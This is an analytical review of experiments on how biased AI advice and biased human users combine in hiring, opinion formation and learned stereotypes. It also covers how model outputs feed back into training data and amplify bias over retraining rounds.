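The height of the line, a, can shift if the AI favours men or women. The slope, b, measures how strongly a participant's own preference affects the choice. If people followed the discriminatory AI mainly when they already preferred men, b would be larger in that group than in the group without AI. If they followed the AI instead of their own judgement, b would be smaller. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the lines were parallel, for nationality as well as gender, so the AI shifted choices without changing how strongly people's own preferences affected them.

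Parallel lines mean the two biases added together without compounding. The result is fairly convincing because the model measures effects in percentage points and most choices were near 50%, which left plenty of room for compounding to appear. Each group made more than 5,500 choices, so a large interaction would have been hard to miss. A small one could still have been missed, since 12 choices by one person are less informative than one choice each by 12 people.

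The same study's conclusion seems to contradict this. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when its preferences matched their own, and overruled the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. That sounds like selective adherence, which would make the lines steeper.

Both findings can be true, because agreeing with advice is different from being influenced by it. For example, without advice, people who prefer men might choose the man 60% of the time, and people who prefer women might choose him 40% of the time. If an AI then recommends the man and raises both figures by 5 points, to 65% and 45%, people who prefer men will appear to follow the AI much more often. But the 20-point gap existed before the advice, which influenced both groups equally.

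The European Commission's summary of the project is consistent with this reading. It describes choices made with the fair AI as less biased by gender but still affected by participants' own biases. The same problem applies to any study that measures selective adherence by how often people agree with advice, including the Dutch experiments. Unless the study also records what similar people choose without advice, a high rate of agreement may show only that the user and the machine already shared a bias.

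### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments gave people very different reasons to accept or reject the advice.

| Experiment | Other information | Reward for good choices | Warning about bias | Measure of user bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A written evaluation that conflicts with the score | No | No, but a scandal preceded the third experiment | None for individuals |
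| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Career histories that can expose unequal scores | No | No | Feelings and beliefs about Turkish people |
| Wilson and colleagues | Equally good résumés | No | No | IAT and ratings of competence |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Applicants' characteristics and interview scores | Yes | Yes | Stated preferences between types of applicant |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose between equally qualified people, so they could use a recommendation as a tie-breaker without overlooking a better applicant. The only warning against following it was the racial pattern in the recommendations, so this is not a clear case of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants could see a written evaluation that contradicted the score, and most of them trusted the evaluation. A real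 recruiter will face both situations, but biased advice can cause the most discrimination when the applicants are hard to tell apart.

Time and familiarity with the job matter too. Four minutes is not long to read five résumés, and Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of 2,300 exercises because participants chose the unqualified applicant. In the German study, people changed the scores less for a software developer's job than for a manager's. The researchers suggest that participants knew less about software development and so stayed closer to the score they were shown. If they are right, a recruiter will rely on a chatbot most when she is hiring for a job she doesn't understand, which is also when she is least likely to spot its mistakes.

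Money may have had less influence than one might expect. Only Gaudeul and colleagues paid participants for good choices, and those participants still ignored advice that would have earned them more, perhaps partly because nobody told them whether their choices were turning out well. In follow-up interviews, professionals complained about this lack of feedback and said they could judge individual cases better than the AI.

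People do not always resist a bias they can see. The Dutch civil servants may have done so, but Gaudeul and colleagues' participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, even though they knew which they had. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, resistance depended on whom the bias favoured. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severely biased advice changed choices by only about 4% on average when it matched the racial stereotype, but by about 49% when it contradicted the stereotype. This is the reverse of selective adherence, because these participants resisted the advice that fitted it. They may have recognised a familiar kind of discrimination and missed an unfamiliar one.

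Two recent experiments suggest that explicit information about bias can help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that people made alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual display explaining its ethnic bias. The explanations made decisions fairer. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a common economic misconception with GPT-4.1, and the model was less persuasive if the researchers had warned them that it was biased against their party. Such a warning gives people a political reason to resist, which a recruiter who learns that an AI shares her own prejudice does not have.

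The studies also differ in what they mean by a biased user. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how participants treated a Dutch and a Moroccan name, but didn't measure anyone's prejudice. An IAT measures a general association that may have little to do with a particular hiring decision. Gaudeul and colleagues asked people which applicants they preferred for the task they were about to do, which should predict their choices much better. But they also showed participants a table of their own preferences, which may have encouraged them to choose consistently. Participants could also have hidden a prejudice they didn't want to admit.

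These differences make the evidence against strong compounding more persuasive than a count of studies would suggest. The study with the most relevant measure of user bias could have shown an interaction between user bias and model bias, but it found that their effects were additive. The studies that seem to support selective adherence either do not separate it from ordinary discrimination or rest on a single weak correlation. But all these studies test only how people respond to advice that someone else prepared.

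### What happens when users write the prompts

None of the four experiments used a live chatbot. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, and Wilson and colleagues wrote or simulated the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues used a classifier. Participants couldn't phrase a question, mention an opinion or ask for another list. Their biases could therefore affect how they read the advice but not its content. If a chatbot's answer reflects a view of mothers that a recruiter expressed in her prompt, and she accepts the answer because it agrees with her, these experiments would capture only her acceptance.

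*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) studied how people respond to pension advice from general-purpose language models. After reading a recommendation, 81% of participants changed how they had divided their savings. Different models gave different advice on identical information, and a substantial part of that difference carried over into people's final choices. The experiment shows that the partial influence Gaudeul and colleagues found with a classifier also occurs with generative AI, although few people would call a preference between pension funds a prejudice.

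The experiment with GPT-4.1 went further by letting people hold a live conversation. It varied the warning they received about the model's bias but didn't compare a biased model with a neutral one, so it can't show how a user's bias and a model's bias combine.

A hiring experiment could separate the effect user bias might have on prompts from the effect it might have on how users judge the answers. Recruiters with known preferences would each write a prompt about the same set of applicants. Some would see the chatbot's answer to their own prompt, and others would see its answer to a prompt from a recruiter with different preferences. If biased recruiters made more biased choices only after seeing answers to their own prompts, the prompts would be responsible. If they favoured the same applicants whichever answer they saw, the bias would lie mainly in how they judged the advice.

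Political experiments have come closest to showing what biased users do with biased advice. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk freely with GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the model their plan, discussed it in at least three messages and then made a final decision.

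People moved towards the model's politics even when they disagreed with them. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education spending by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education spending by 5.0 points and cut public safety spending by 6.6. In both parties, the largest changes were among people who talked to the model with opposing politics.

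The other task asked for opinions on less familiar subjects, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model made Democrats significantly more favourable than the neutral model did, but had no significant effect on Republicans. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans already agreed so strongly that their support could hardly increase. In terms of the two-by-two test, the joint effect of a conservative user and a conservative model appears to be smaller than the sum of their separate effects, but the researchers analysed each party separately and so didn't test the difference. The study also had no politically neutral participants.

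Sharma and colleagues found almost the opposite in their experiment with an opinionated chat system. When the system's answers supported a user's view, opinions became more polarised on every measure than with a neutral system. When the answers supported the opposing view, they had little effect, except that people wrote more balanced essays. This looks much more like selective adherence, and it is the best evidence for compounding from an experiment in which people wrote their own queries.

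Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Fisher and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model, and someone who already agrees with it can't move very far. Sharma and colleagues looked at whether people became more attached to views they already held. The conversations also differed. On the unfamiliar topics, about 81% of Fisher and colleagues' participants began by asking what the topic was, which gave the model little sign of their politics. Sharma and colleagues' participants asked about policies on which they already had opinions, and those whose system shared their views asked more one-sided questions. A recruiter who types "How long will she need to catch up?" is behaving more like Sharma and colleagues' participants.

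## How exposure to biased output changes people's judgement

Suppose the recruiter uses a chatbot that favours men for six months, and then her company cancels the subscription. Her shortlists may go back to what they were before, which would mean she had only been following advice. Or she may keep preferring men, because hundreds of lists have changed her idea of what a good analyst looks like. She would then have adopted the model's bias, and it would affect applicants the chatbot never assessed.

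### Separating learned bias from advice-taking

Most of the hiring experiments can't distinguish advice-taking from learning, because participants had the advice in front of them when they chose. A better design measures people's judgement before, during and after exposure. A change during exposure could be advice-taking, learning or both. A change that remains after the advice is removed is learning, provided that a control group doing the same tasks without the biased output doesn't change in the same way.

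The control group matters because people change with practice. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. At first they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, when the right figure was 50%. Over the rest of the session the figure averaged 51.9%, with no help from anyone. The size of a learned bias is therefore the difference between two changes:

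learned bias = (after − before, exposed group) − (after − before, control group).

Researchers who assign people to groups at random can skip the baseline measurement, since the groups should start out alike on average, but then they can't tell which individuals changed. Another shortcut is to ask for each person's own answer before showing the advice, as von Felten and colleagues did in their experiment on dengue fever. This can show whether people learn while they still use the tool, but not whether the learning lasts.

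### From people to a model and back to people

Glickman and Sharot's research, with 1,401 participants in all, is the best-known evidence that biased AI makes people more biased. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged the average emotion. Half the sets were sadder and half happier. The researchers trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. Then 50 new people did 150 trials alone and 300 with the classifier, where they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs.

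| Stage | Share of "more sad" answers |
|---|---|
| First group, working alone | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before using the classifier | 49.9% |
| New group's own answers, first 50 trials with the classifier | 50.7% |
| New group's own answers, last 50 trials with the classifier | 61.4% |

People gave the answers behind the last two figures before they saw the classifier's output for the same faces, so they can't have been copying it.

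The classifier was more biased than its training data because the data were noisy, with only 63% of the first group's answers correct. When the researchers used correct answers instead and switched 3% of them to "more sad", the classifier's bias was only 3 points. When they used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", the classifier answered "more sad" every time. Zhao and colleagues had described this strategy of always choosing the more common label. A chatbot doesn't have to follow it, so the jump from 53% to 65% is a poor guide to how far a language model would amplify its users' biases.

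Glickman and Sharot describe the new group's shift as an increase in their initial bias. But that bias appeared only in the first block of trials (52.2%), and practice had removed it by the later ones (49.2%). The experiment therefore shows a biased model creating bias in people who had almost none. That is worrying, but it covers only the neutral users in the two-by-two test, not the biased ones. People also had some reason to change their judgements. They saw the classifier's answers but not the correct ones, and Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that learning from a system that seems superior can be perfectly rational.

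To test whether people would also spread the bias, the researchers replaced the classifier with humans. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged ten sets of faces themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group. People who then worked with these human answers picked up no measurable bias, but the human partners were much less biased than the classifier, so there was less bias to learn. Two more groups of 50 saw mislabelled answers. One group believed the classifier's answers came from a person, and the other believed human answers came from an AI.

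| Real source | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Shift in their own first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | +6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | +3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | +2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | +0.9 points (not significant) |

Labelling the source as an AI or a human strongly affected how often people changed their answers when it disagreed with them, but had less effect on what they learned from it. People who thought the source was an AI changed about 32% of the answers it disagreed with, whether or not it really was one. Yet their own later answers shifted more than twice as far when the source was the real AI classifier. People who thought the classifier was a human changed their answers only half as often, and they still became more biased. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor measure of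 how much they learn from it. The hiring studies mostly measured how often people accepted advice, so they may have missed part of the effect.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they observed only part of one. Bias passed from people to a model and from the model to a new group of people, but the researchers did not feed that group's changed answers back into the model. To test the full loop, they would have had to train a second classifier on those answers and compare it with the first. The result is hard to predict, because the group's last answers were still less biased than the first classifier's, but a second classifier might have amplified their bias again. In the next two experiments, the AI output was fixed in advance, so no loop could form.

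### Accurate advice also rubs off

The second experiment used simple programs with fixed rules. For each display of moving dots, 120 people estimated the percentage that moved to the right. Then, before seeing a program's answer, they decided how much weight to give it. They worked with three programs in turn: one that was always correct, one that was about 25 points too high on average, and one that was about as far off but in no consistent direction.

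People's own estimates were 0.6 points too high at the start and 2.7 points too high with the biased program, so they absorbed roughly 2 of the program's 25 points of bias. A separate group of 50, who used only the biased program and used it for longer, shifted by 5 points. The accurate program reduced the average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In another group of 50, who used only the accurate program, the error fell by 3.6 points. People can evidently learn good judgement from a machine in the same way that they learn bad judgement.

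Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot conclude that people underestimated the biased program's influence, which they say was just as large. This conclusion is less convincing than the rest of the experiment because they compare a change in bias with a change in error, which are different quantities, and treat the lack of a significant difference as equality. One of the two calculations also divides each person's shift by their initial bias, which was close to zero for the group as a whole.

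### Pictures of people at work

Only the third experiment used generative AI. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. 100 people completed 100 trials before and after viewing a series of images. In each trial, they saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants viewed 100 sets of three Stable Diffusion pictures, for a second and a half per set, and the other half viewed abstract patterns.

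Participants who saw the generated managers chose White men 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The learned bias, which is the difference between these two changes, is about 7 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot report that a follow-up experiment replicated the finding. The share for Asian women fell the most, from 20.2% to 17.1%.

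However, participants may have guessed the purpose, because they answered the same question before and after looking at pictures that the researchers said were AI-generated images of financial managers. Someone who wanted to be helpful, or who took the pictures as a hint about the right answer, would have picked more White men. The control group saw abstract patterns, which gave no such hint. Showing them a balanced set of managers would have made a fairer comparison. The problem is smaller in the first two experiments, because participants earned a bonus for performance and so had a reason to answer accurately.

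In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) took more care to hide the purpose of their research from participants. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans believed they were testing a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, including twelve occupations such as physicist and nurse, and counted how many of the four pictures for each prompt looked like real photographs. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion, but the researchers controlled how many showed women. Participants then took an IAT that measured how strongly they associated brilliance with men and friendliness with women. Higher scores mean a stronger stereotype.

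| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | – | 0.18 | – |
| Neutral objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four people stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four people counter-stereotypical | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Seeing stereotyped pictures did not increase the stereotype. For the fully stereotyped set, the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 0.16 standard deviations. Sim and colleagues suggest that a short exposure may add little to an association that is already strong. But individual scores varied widely around the average of 0.20, so most people's scores could still have risen.

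Counter-stereotypical pictures halved the average score in Study 1. In Study 2, people who saw them scored lower than people who saw no pictures, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). They did not score significantly lower than people who saw neutral objects, although the paper's abstract reports a significant difference from that group in both studies. Study 3 found no reduction. Averaged over the three studies, the gap between the counter-stereotypical and neutral groups is about 0.04, or a tenth of a standard deviation, which could be due to chance. Sim and colleagues speculate that political news had tired people out in February 2025, when they ran Study 3, but they have no data on this. People's stated views on gender and brilliance did not change.

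Older research is also divided. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes a study in which pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people lowered racial bias on the Implicit Association Test, but notes doubts about how well such methods work. *Online images amplify gender bias* concludes that pictures from sources such as Google strengthen gender bias in the people who see them.

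Participants' wish to be helpful may not explain Glickman and Sharot's result, because they also tested a more direct association than Sim and colleagues did. Glickman and Sharot showed people 300 pictures of a single occupation and then asked about that occupation. Sim and colleagues showed 48 pictures across twelve occupations, half of them stereotypically female, and measured an association that the pictures didn't show directly. A person could come to think of financial managers as White men without changing her view of who is brilliant. That narrower belief might do more harm if the recruiter is hiring a financial manager.

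Labelling pictures as AI-generated may not stop them from biasing people's judgement. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) showed people six pictures of workers in an occupation and asked questions such as what percentage of American accountants are men. The answers did not differ significantly depending on whether the label credited an AI or an artist.

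### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People who write with AI see its output and decide whether to put their own name to it. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers completed a survey about their own opinions. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), the university's account of the study, people with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

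The posts are weak evidence of a change of mind, since a writer in a hurry may accept whatever the assistant offers. The survey is better evidence because people answered it without the assistant's suggestions. Even so, someone who has just argued that social media is harmful may want her survey answers to sound consistent with that. She may also have thought of fewer arguments on the other side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the ones it suggests.

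A larger study extended the finding to policies on which people often have firm views. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' writing and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position. Most participants were unaware of the assistant's bias, which makes it less likely that they were trying to give the researchers the result they wanted.

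Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that they shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, a wish to stay consistent with text they had accepted can't fully explain the shift. People may have read the suggestions as arguments, much as readers in Leung and Urminsky's experiment were swayed by a chatbot's answer to a slanted query.

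An opinion about standardised tests is very different from a prejudice. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text and gender bias, draws on earlier research to distinguish weaker beliefs, which respond to new evidence, from implicit biases, which are hard to change for long. It also notes that suggestions of a whole paragraph may influence opinions more than single words do. A recruiter who lets an assistant draft whole assessments of applicants might therefore be influenced more than one who uses it to finish her sentences, but the experiments on opinions did not test assessments of people.

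### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

The clearest evidence that people keep a model's errors comes from an experiment with an invented disease. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. A sample was diseased if one colour was more common and healthy if the other was. A supposed AI labelled each sample positive or negative. It was right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. People who worked without the AI found even these samples fairly easy to classify.

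In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples, including ten of this kind. Those with the AI got 2.2 of the ten wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The students may simply have been following the AI's advice, so the second experiment, with 199 people, added 25 samples that everyone classified without it. While they had the AI's help, its users got 35% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 6% for the control group. Without it, they still got 18% wrong, compared with 5%, so a little under half of the gap remained.

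More of the bias persisted in the third experiment, in which 197 people worked both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37% of the critical samples, and still made errors on 33% when they later worked without it. Those who started alone made errors on only 7%, which showed that they could do the task, but this practice did not protect them, and their error rate rose to 37% when they worked with the AI.

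Users of the AI also carried its bias over to new samples. When a sample had equal numbers of dark and light cells, no answer was correct. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of five such samples in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 in the control group. They seem to have learned a slightly different rule for where illness begins, which is reasonable if they assumed the AI knew more about the disease. But 58% of them reported noticing mistakes in its advice. People also differed widely in how often they followed the AI. Error rates during the AI phase had a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 39 points, so some participants must have followed it almost every time while many others ignored it.

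Vicente and Matute's experiments don't support their claim that biased advice can influence people "in the long term", because the phase without the AI came in the same session as the advice. Lisa Fazio, a psychologist not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the finding was new and suggested that even brief contact with a flawed model could have lasting effects. It may, but testing this would require bringing people back after days or weeks. In the second experiment, the error rate roughly halved as soon as the advice stopped, which gives some reason to expect the effect to fade.

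In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) kept the same short interval in three more experiments, with 25 unaided samples at the end. In the last experiment, people who had used the AI made more errors than people who had worked alone, even after a warning that it could be wrong. The paper also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues of doctors who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions in their work. The way the doctors made decisions changed, apparently because they had guessed which criteria the model used. Their repeated exposure is closer to the recruiter's six months, although a case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

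There is even less evidence about how long effects on social stereotypes last. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the effects they found last. Sim and colleagues gave some participants the IAT again about ten weeks later, but the stereotyped pictures had not raised scores initially, so the retest couldn't show whether a learned stereotype persists. People outside the laboratory also see such pictures repeatedly. Repetition could sustain a weak effect that would fade after one session, or people could get used to the pictures and stop learning from them.

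### Whether biased people change more

User bias and model bias would compound if people who already held a stereotype learned more from a model that reproduced it. Hardly any of these experiments can test this. Glickman and Sharot's second group had lost its bias before using the classifier, and participants could not already be prejudiced about an invented disease. Sim and colleagues measured stereotypes only after exposure. They found that people who often used image generators expressed more sexist views, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. Frequent users also responded more to counter-stereotypical pictures, but only in Study 1, and older people did so only in Study 2.

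Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, measured people's bias before showing them any recommendations. In four experiments, 782 participants chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Every group started with a gender bias. Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes strengthened this bias, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed it. In the second experiment, participants' final bias was 46% of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations, but only 29% of the bias in the contrary ones. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads more easily when it reinforces an existing bias.

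The comparison ignores people's initial bias. Suppose a group starts with a bias equal to 8% of the bias in the recommendations, and either kind of advice moves the group by 38 percentage points. The group will end at 46% after stereotyped advice and at 30% in the opposite direction after contrary advice, although both had the same influence. An initial bias of that size would explain almost the entire gap. Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring experiment raised the same difficulty.

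Participants also accepted some recommendations more readily than others. For photographs of women, they accepted stereotypically male traits as often as stereotypically female ones, but for photographs of men, they were less willing to accept female traits. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of campaigning have weakened stereotypes about women more than those about men. These results only cover the advice people took while it was on the screen, and they may have returned to their first impressions as soon as it stopped.

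## How biased outputs return as data and affect inequality

What a recruiter types, decides and publishes while using a chatbot can become input for a model. This can create a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces covered only part of such a loop. A complete loop could make bias grow, stabilize or fade, depending largely on how much of the new input comes from people the model hasn't influenced.

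### Three return paths

Biased output returns to the model most quickly through the user's next prompt. If a model gives a recruiter a shortlist of men, that list becomes part of the input for its next reply. The recruiter may also ask different questions after reading it, as Sharma, Liao and Xiao's participants did when their chat system agreed with them. This can happen many times in an afternoon without retraining the model, but it affects only one user and the people she is judging.

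Biased outputs can also return more slowly, through recorded decisions. Suppose the company later trains a screening tool on past applications, each labelled "interviewed" or "rejected". The recruiter's choices now serve as the correct answers, and the data don't show whether a rejected applicant would have done badly. *Fairness in AI* (2024) uses a similar hiring example and adds that women may stop applying if a system keeps rejecting them. Wang, Cai and colleagues describe the same problem with language models in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. If a model serves one group of users badly, they send it fewer queries, and the developer then has less of their data for the next version. Developers can check recorded labels for errors, but they have no record of applications that people never sent.

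Published output, such as the recruiter's job advertisement, can also return as training data. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, mention that unrealistic AI-generated pictures came to dominate image search results for baby peacocks. A developer who collects pictures from the web will pick up some of these. Output returns slowly this way and is mixed with a great deal of human work, but it can affect everyone who uses the next model.

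### A simple model of growth

Some invented figures show what a loop would need in order to make bias grow. Suppose a user starts with a bias of u₀. In each round, the model takes her current bias uₙ and returns it multiplied by g, and she moves a share s of the way towards the result:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + s(g·uₙ − uₙ) = [1 + s(g − 1)]·uₙ.

If the model multiplies the user's bias by 1.2 and she moves a fifth of the way toward its output, her bias is multiplied by 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04 each round. It grows by 48% in ten rounds, so a preference for men of 10 percentage points becomes 14.8. If the model instead multiplies her bias by 0.8, her bias falls by about a third in ten rounds.

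People don't form each judgement only from the last one. Suppose that her original view sets a share a of every new judgement:

uₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)·[1 + s(g − 1)]·uₙ + a·u₀.

When a = 0.1, this becomes 0.936·uₙ + 0.1·u₀. Bias still grows, but it levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.936), or about 1.56, times its initial value. The 10-point preference reaches 12.7 points after ten rounds and eventually approaches about 15.6.

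The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model responds to the user. A sycophantic chatbot might, but if a chatbot favours men by 12 points whatever the user says, repeated exposure would only pull a user who favours them by 10 points towards 12. This isn't a feedback loop, because the model's bias stays fixed, and it can't make the user more biased than the model.

The equation also assumes that bias compounds, so a user with no bias stays at zero while a biased user gets worse. Gaudeul and colleagues' hiring experiment found that the two biases added together, which would correspond to a model that adds 2 points to whatever bias it receives. In the first round, both versions return 12 points to a user who starts at 10. After ten rounds, the user is at 14.8 points if the model multiplies and 14.0 if it adds, a difference that few experiments could detect. After fifty rounds,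 the figures would be 71 and 30. An experiment with one or two rounds can therefore show that bias increased, but it can't establish that bias will compound.

### How new human data limits growth

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a limit for loops in which a model's outputs join its training data. In their main example, some people tag their photographs by hand and others let a model do it, and a developer then collects all the photographs and retrains the model. Each round adds m samples with human labels and k samples with model labels to everything collected before. If a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, then its bias will never differ from that of the original human labels by more than

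[(m + k) / m] · δ.

A shortcut shows where this comes from. Suppose the training data has settled at a bias of B above the human labels. A model trained on it has a bias of at most B + δ, and its labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data. The human labels have no excess bias, so in the worst case the data stays where it is when

B = [k / (m + k)] · (B + δ), which gives B = (k / m) · δ.

The model's bias is δ higher than the data's, which gives the formula. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels each round, and a δ of 2 percentage points, bias can reach 8 points in the data and 10 in the model. If half the new labels came from people, the limit for the model would be 4 points, and if none did, there would be no limit.

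The main assumption, which Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness, is that the training method stays within δ of the data's bias whatever labels the data contains, and that δ does not rise as the dataset grows. They illustrate this with photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses, two-thirds of them labelled as nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label will label every new worker a nurse. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share labelled as nurses rises to 83%. A model that samples labels according to their probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

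Their experiments support the idea that faithful models are more stable. In one, half of the pictures in a large collection showed dogs. Over about 90 rounds of retraining, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points when half of the new labels came from the model, and by 0.8 points when 80% did. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

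Gender bias grew much more in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with the imSitu photographs, which Zhao and colleagues had also used. In activities where women were the majority, women made up 70% of the people in the human labels and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, their share of the predictions was 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80%. The bound was too loose to be informative, because a δ of 20 points allows the share to reach 100% in either case. Most of the bias appeared before any model output had returned as data, since the first model accounted for 20 of the 27 points in the 80% case. In activities where men were the majority, the predictions became more male.

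For text, Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on data in which the model had written 80% of the new sentence endings. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive writing. The average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per output with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the bound because beam search doesn't meet the bound's assumption. About 23% of the human text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's output. The toxic share didn't change with sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, so the loop exaggerated the model's initial error of producing less toxic text than people did.

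Chatbots usually sample their outputs, so they may be fairly stable, but RLHF can make them reflect the training text less faithfully. It is hard to know what δ would be for a social bias in such a model.

A more serious limitation is that Taori and Hashimoto assume human labels never change. If people absorb a model's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, the m new human labels will also drift and no longer stabilize the loop. People also choose which outputs to publish. Suppose an image generator draws equal numbers of men and women as managers, and users post every picture of a man but discard half of the pictures of women. Men then make up 67% of the published pictures. If a new model learns only from those pictures and reproduces their proportions exactly, 67% of its managers will be men, and the same selection by users will raise the published share to 80%, then to 89% after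 another round. The odds that a published manager is a man double every round, even though the model itself amplifies nothing (δ is zero). Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge that users select outputs to suit their preferences, but leave this effect to future work.

### Retraining models on their own output

Wyllie and colleagues studied how fairness changes over several generations of models. In one arrangement, each classifier learned from labels produced by the previous classifier. In another, each image generator learned from its predecessor's pictures. When both processes ran together on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely. The generators tended to converge on the majority because rare kinds of picture are the easiest to lose when each model trains on only a sample of the previous model's output. But the chain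 of classifiers received no new human labels (m = 0 in Taori and Hashimoto's terms), so the experiment tested the worst case.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political bias through successive versions of GPT-2. They trained the first version on 1,518 American news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. This version then generated a synthetic copy of each article by predicting what followed its title and each short block of its text. They trained the next version only on these synthetic articles. After each of ten rounds, a classifier labelled the synthetic articles by political leaning.

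Before this training, GPT-2 already wrote right-leaning articles 46.8% of the time, far above the third that a balanced model would produce. Training on the balanced human articles raised the figure to 53.7%. It peaked at 67.6% after six rounds of synthetic training and then stabilised. As with the imSitu photographs, much of the bias existed before the loop began. Wang and colleagues also had the model generate text without random sampling, the kind of method that Taori and Hashimoto would expect to be unstable.

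Although the classifier was accurate on human journalism, the percentages from later rounds should be treated with some caution because the synthetic text was largely incoherent by the tenth round. Even the first version's rewrite of an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy repeats one phrase several times in a row. Wang and colleagues' close reading of that rewrite supports the finding of a rightward shift, since "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants" and critical passages disappeared. But the classifier gave it a 99.6% probability of being centre-leaning.

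Mixing in human articles helped. When Wang and colleagues kept a random 10% of the real articles in every round, only 41.9% of the final output leaned right. Keeping all the earlier training data gave a similar figure, 42.7%. They then repeated the experiment starting with only centre-leaning articles, and the centre-leaning share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% of the real data kept. They count this as a failure to prevent amplification. However, old human data can only move a model back towards the bias in that data. The human articles here were all centre-leaning, so the later models moved closer to the original data while amplifying the first model's bias.

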